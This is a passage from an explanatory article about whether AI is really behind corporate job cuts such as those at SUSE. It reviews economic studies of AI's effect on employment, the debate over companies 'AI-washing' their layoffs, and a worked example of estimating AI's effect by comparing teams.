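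The American rules probably wouldn't apply to SUSE, since few offices of a company its size could lose enough people at once to require a notice. European law requires an employer planning a collective redundancy to give its reasons to staff representatives and the authorities. The employer doesn't have to state separately whether automation is a reason, so it can give only "reorganisation".

### Studies of employment

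Economists can test for AI's effect without relying on employers' stated reasons by studying employment data. They usually start by estimating each occupation's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Programmers and customer service agents score high, and roofers and nursing aides score low. Researchers then check whether employment in the more exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in the less exposed ones.

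The most discussed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare people of the same age at the same company in the same month whose occupations were more or less exposed to AI. If weak sales or high interest rates were shrinking a company, employment should have fallen in both groups, so the comparison would remove most of that effect.

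In the paper's August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Pay changed little.

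Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues measured exposure to AI but did not know which companies had adopted it, and something else may have affected the same young workers at the same time. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which tends to hurt junior programmers first. The team got similar results when they left out technology companies and computing jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

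*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University, comes closer to measuring AI use. They used CVs and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies. They treated a company as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, while senior employment kept growing.

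The decline came mainly from slower hiring, with little sign of extra dismissals. If that pattern is general, layoff counts miss most of AI's effect on employment, because companies don't announce that they have decided not to advertise a job. The study's main weakness is that it identifies AI adopters by their advertisements for AI specialists. Companies that post such advertisements are unusual, and they may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. The method also misses companies that only bought their staff an AI subscription.

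*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the best-known European study, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Its first version ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. Users saved only about 3% of their working time.

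Denmark is a good place for such a study because its records cover nearly everyone. But the data end in 2024, before agents could complete a programming task alone, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the tools SUSE could have been using in November 2026. Following people who already have jobs is also a poor way to detect a fall in hiring. The Danish and American results could therefore both be right, since AI could leave most employees' pay and hours unchanged while making it harder for young people to get hired.

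Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, asked whether the whole American labour market was changing unusually fast. Their *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) used the government's household survey and a measure called the dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s*(*i*, now) − *s*(*i*, start)|

Here *s*(*i*) is occupation *i*'s share of all workers. *D* is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If 2% of workers moved from clerical jobs to nursing and nothing else changed, *D* would be 2%.

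Gimbel and her colleagues compared the years since ChatGPT with the years after computers and the internet spread through offices. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but the change had begun before ChatGPT came out. They found no discernible disruption from AI. Their measure covers the whole economy, so it could easily miss a sharp fall in jobs for a small group such as junior programmers. It also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that moves people between occupations.

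The data in all four studies end in 2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since. According to *The job market is healing for everyone—except in the office* (Roytburg, 2026), more recent official figures show that the American information and finance sectors had lost jobs every month for more than a year by spring 2026, while overall job growth was recovering. Many jobs in both sectors are highly exposed to AI, so the figures are suggestive, but they don't test whether AI caused the losses. But Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, on claims that AI was replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

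These studies make it plausible that AI reduces hiring for some junior office jobs. They offer much less support for the claim that AI had forced companies to dismiss many experienced staff by 2025.

### The dispute over AI washing

Critics of AI explanations first question the employer's motives. Andy Challenger said in the July report that naming AI "can win over investors". Naming AI makes a cut look like progress and may spare the company from admitting to weak sales or past over-hiring. Challenger had partly blamed a decade of over-hiring for the technology industry's cuts in 2025.

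Gimbel told *The Guardian* that some companies may be reluctant to blame tariffs for layoffs because they fear the political consequences, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of 'AI‑washing' job cuts*. Employers blamed tariffs for only 7,908 cuts in 2025, about a seventh as many as they blamed on AI. They may have avoided blaming tariffs, as Gimbel suggests, or tariffs may have caused few layoffs.

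The research firm Forrester argued in January 2026 that companies' finances often drive the cuts they blame on AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Forrester expected AI to automate only 6% of US jobs by 2030, and employers to reverse most layoffs attributed to AI as they found the technology hard to put into practice. Rehiring is a good test because a company that soon advertises the same jobs again probably had no AI able to do them. Forrester's forecast now looks less reliable than its point about motives, since AI agents have improved quickly during 2026.

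Employers are also less likely to blame layoffs on AI when investors cannot reward them for it. In a confidential 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, only about 1% of service firms in its region reported laying anyone off because of AI in the previous six months.

Employers may instead keep quiet about AI's role in job cuts. In 2025, Andy Challenger told CFO Dive of his "suspicion" that companies were attributing some AI cuts to "technological update". He still thinks that naming AI can put off current and future employees, and he expects new disclosure rules to make companies more careful about what they announce. The Montefiore case fits this view if the union is right about the software. The empty boxes on New York's state forms fit both this view and AI-washing equally well, because a company that exaggerates AI's role to investors has no reason to repeat the claim to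 the state.

Giella quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced the federal reporting bill with Senator Mark Warner, as saying that AI "is already replacing American workers". His evidence was a projection that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, which is not evidence about layoffs that have already happened. The Harvard finding on hiring is much better support for the view that layoff counts understate AI's effect.

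AI is a believable explanation for some job cuts. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said he had cut his customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents now did some of the work. Fabian Stephany, an economist at the University of Oxford who is sceptical of many AI explanations for layoffs, found this plausible because answering customers' questions online is close to what AI can do. Unlike Benioff, Van Leeuwen did not name the jobs, the numbers or the AI tool in the parts of the memo that reporters quoted.

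The figures for 2025 suggest that both sides could be right about different employers, or about the same employer at different times. Early in the year, companies probably hid some AI cuts by describing them in vaguer terms. Once investors began to like hearing about AI, other companies probably blamed it for cuts they would have made anyway.

Companies can also cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do the work. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) on the April figures, Andy Challenger said that whether or not AI takes over particular jobs, the money that paid for them is going to AI. A company that dismisses 100 people to pay for data centres has made those cuts because of AI, so it would be unfair to call this AI washing if the company is open about the reason.

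### Why an announcement cannot settle the cause

Whether AI caused a job cut depends on what the company would have done without AI. Even an honest statement from the employer can't establish that, because managers usually weigh costs, sales, strategy and new tools together and may not know which of these was decisive. They also tailor their statements to their audience.

A comparison can do better. Suppose a company gives AI tools to half of its support teams, and the other half carries on as before. Each half starts with 100 people. A year later the teams with AI have 85 and the others have 92. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

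(85 − 100) − (92 − 100) = −15 + 8 = −7

AI accounts for about 7 of the 15 jobs lost in the first group, and something that affected everyone, such as weak sales, accounts for the other 8. The company lost 23 jobs in total and could blame AI for all of them in a press release.

The estimate is reliable only if the teams with AI and the teams without it are otherwise alike. If managers gave AI first to the teams they already wanted to shrink, the estimate would wrongly attribute those planned cuts to AI. Assigning the tools to teams at random would solve this, but companies rarely do so. Without random assignment, researchers have to check that both groups were changing in size at the same rate before AI was introduced. They should also record how many requests each group handled. If the teams with AI shrank and their customers waited longer, AI had not replaced the lost staff.

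Comparing teams inside one company would miss the effect Andy Challenger described, in which money for jobs goes to AI instead. If the company paid for its AI tools by cutting jobs everywhere, both groups of teams would shrink, and the comparison would cancel out those cuts. Measuring this effect requires comparing companies with similar growth, debt and ownership, some of which adopted AI much later than others. Few companies match SUSE this closely. Red Hat belongs to IBM and Canonical belongs to its founder, so neither has SUSE's mix of private equity ownership and loans.
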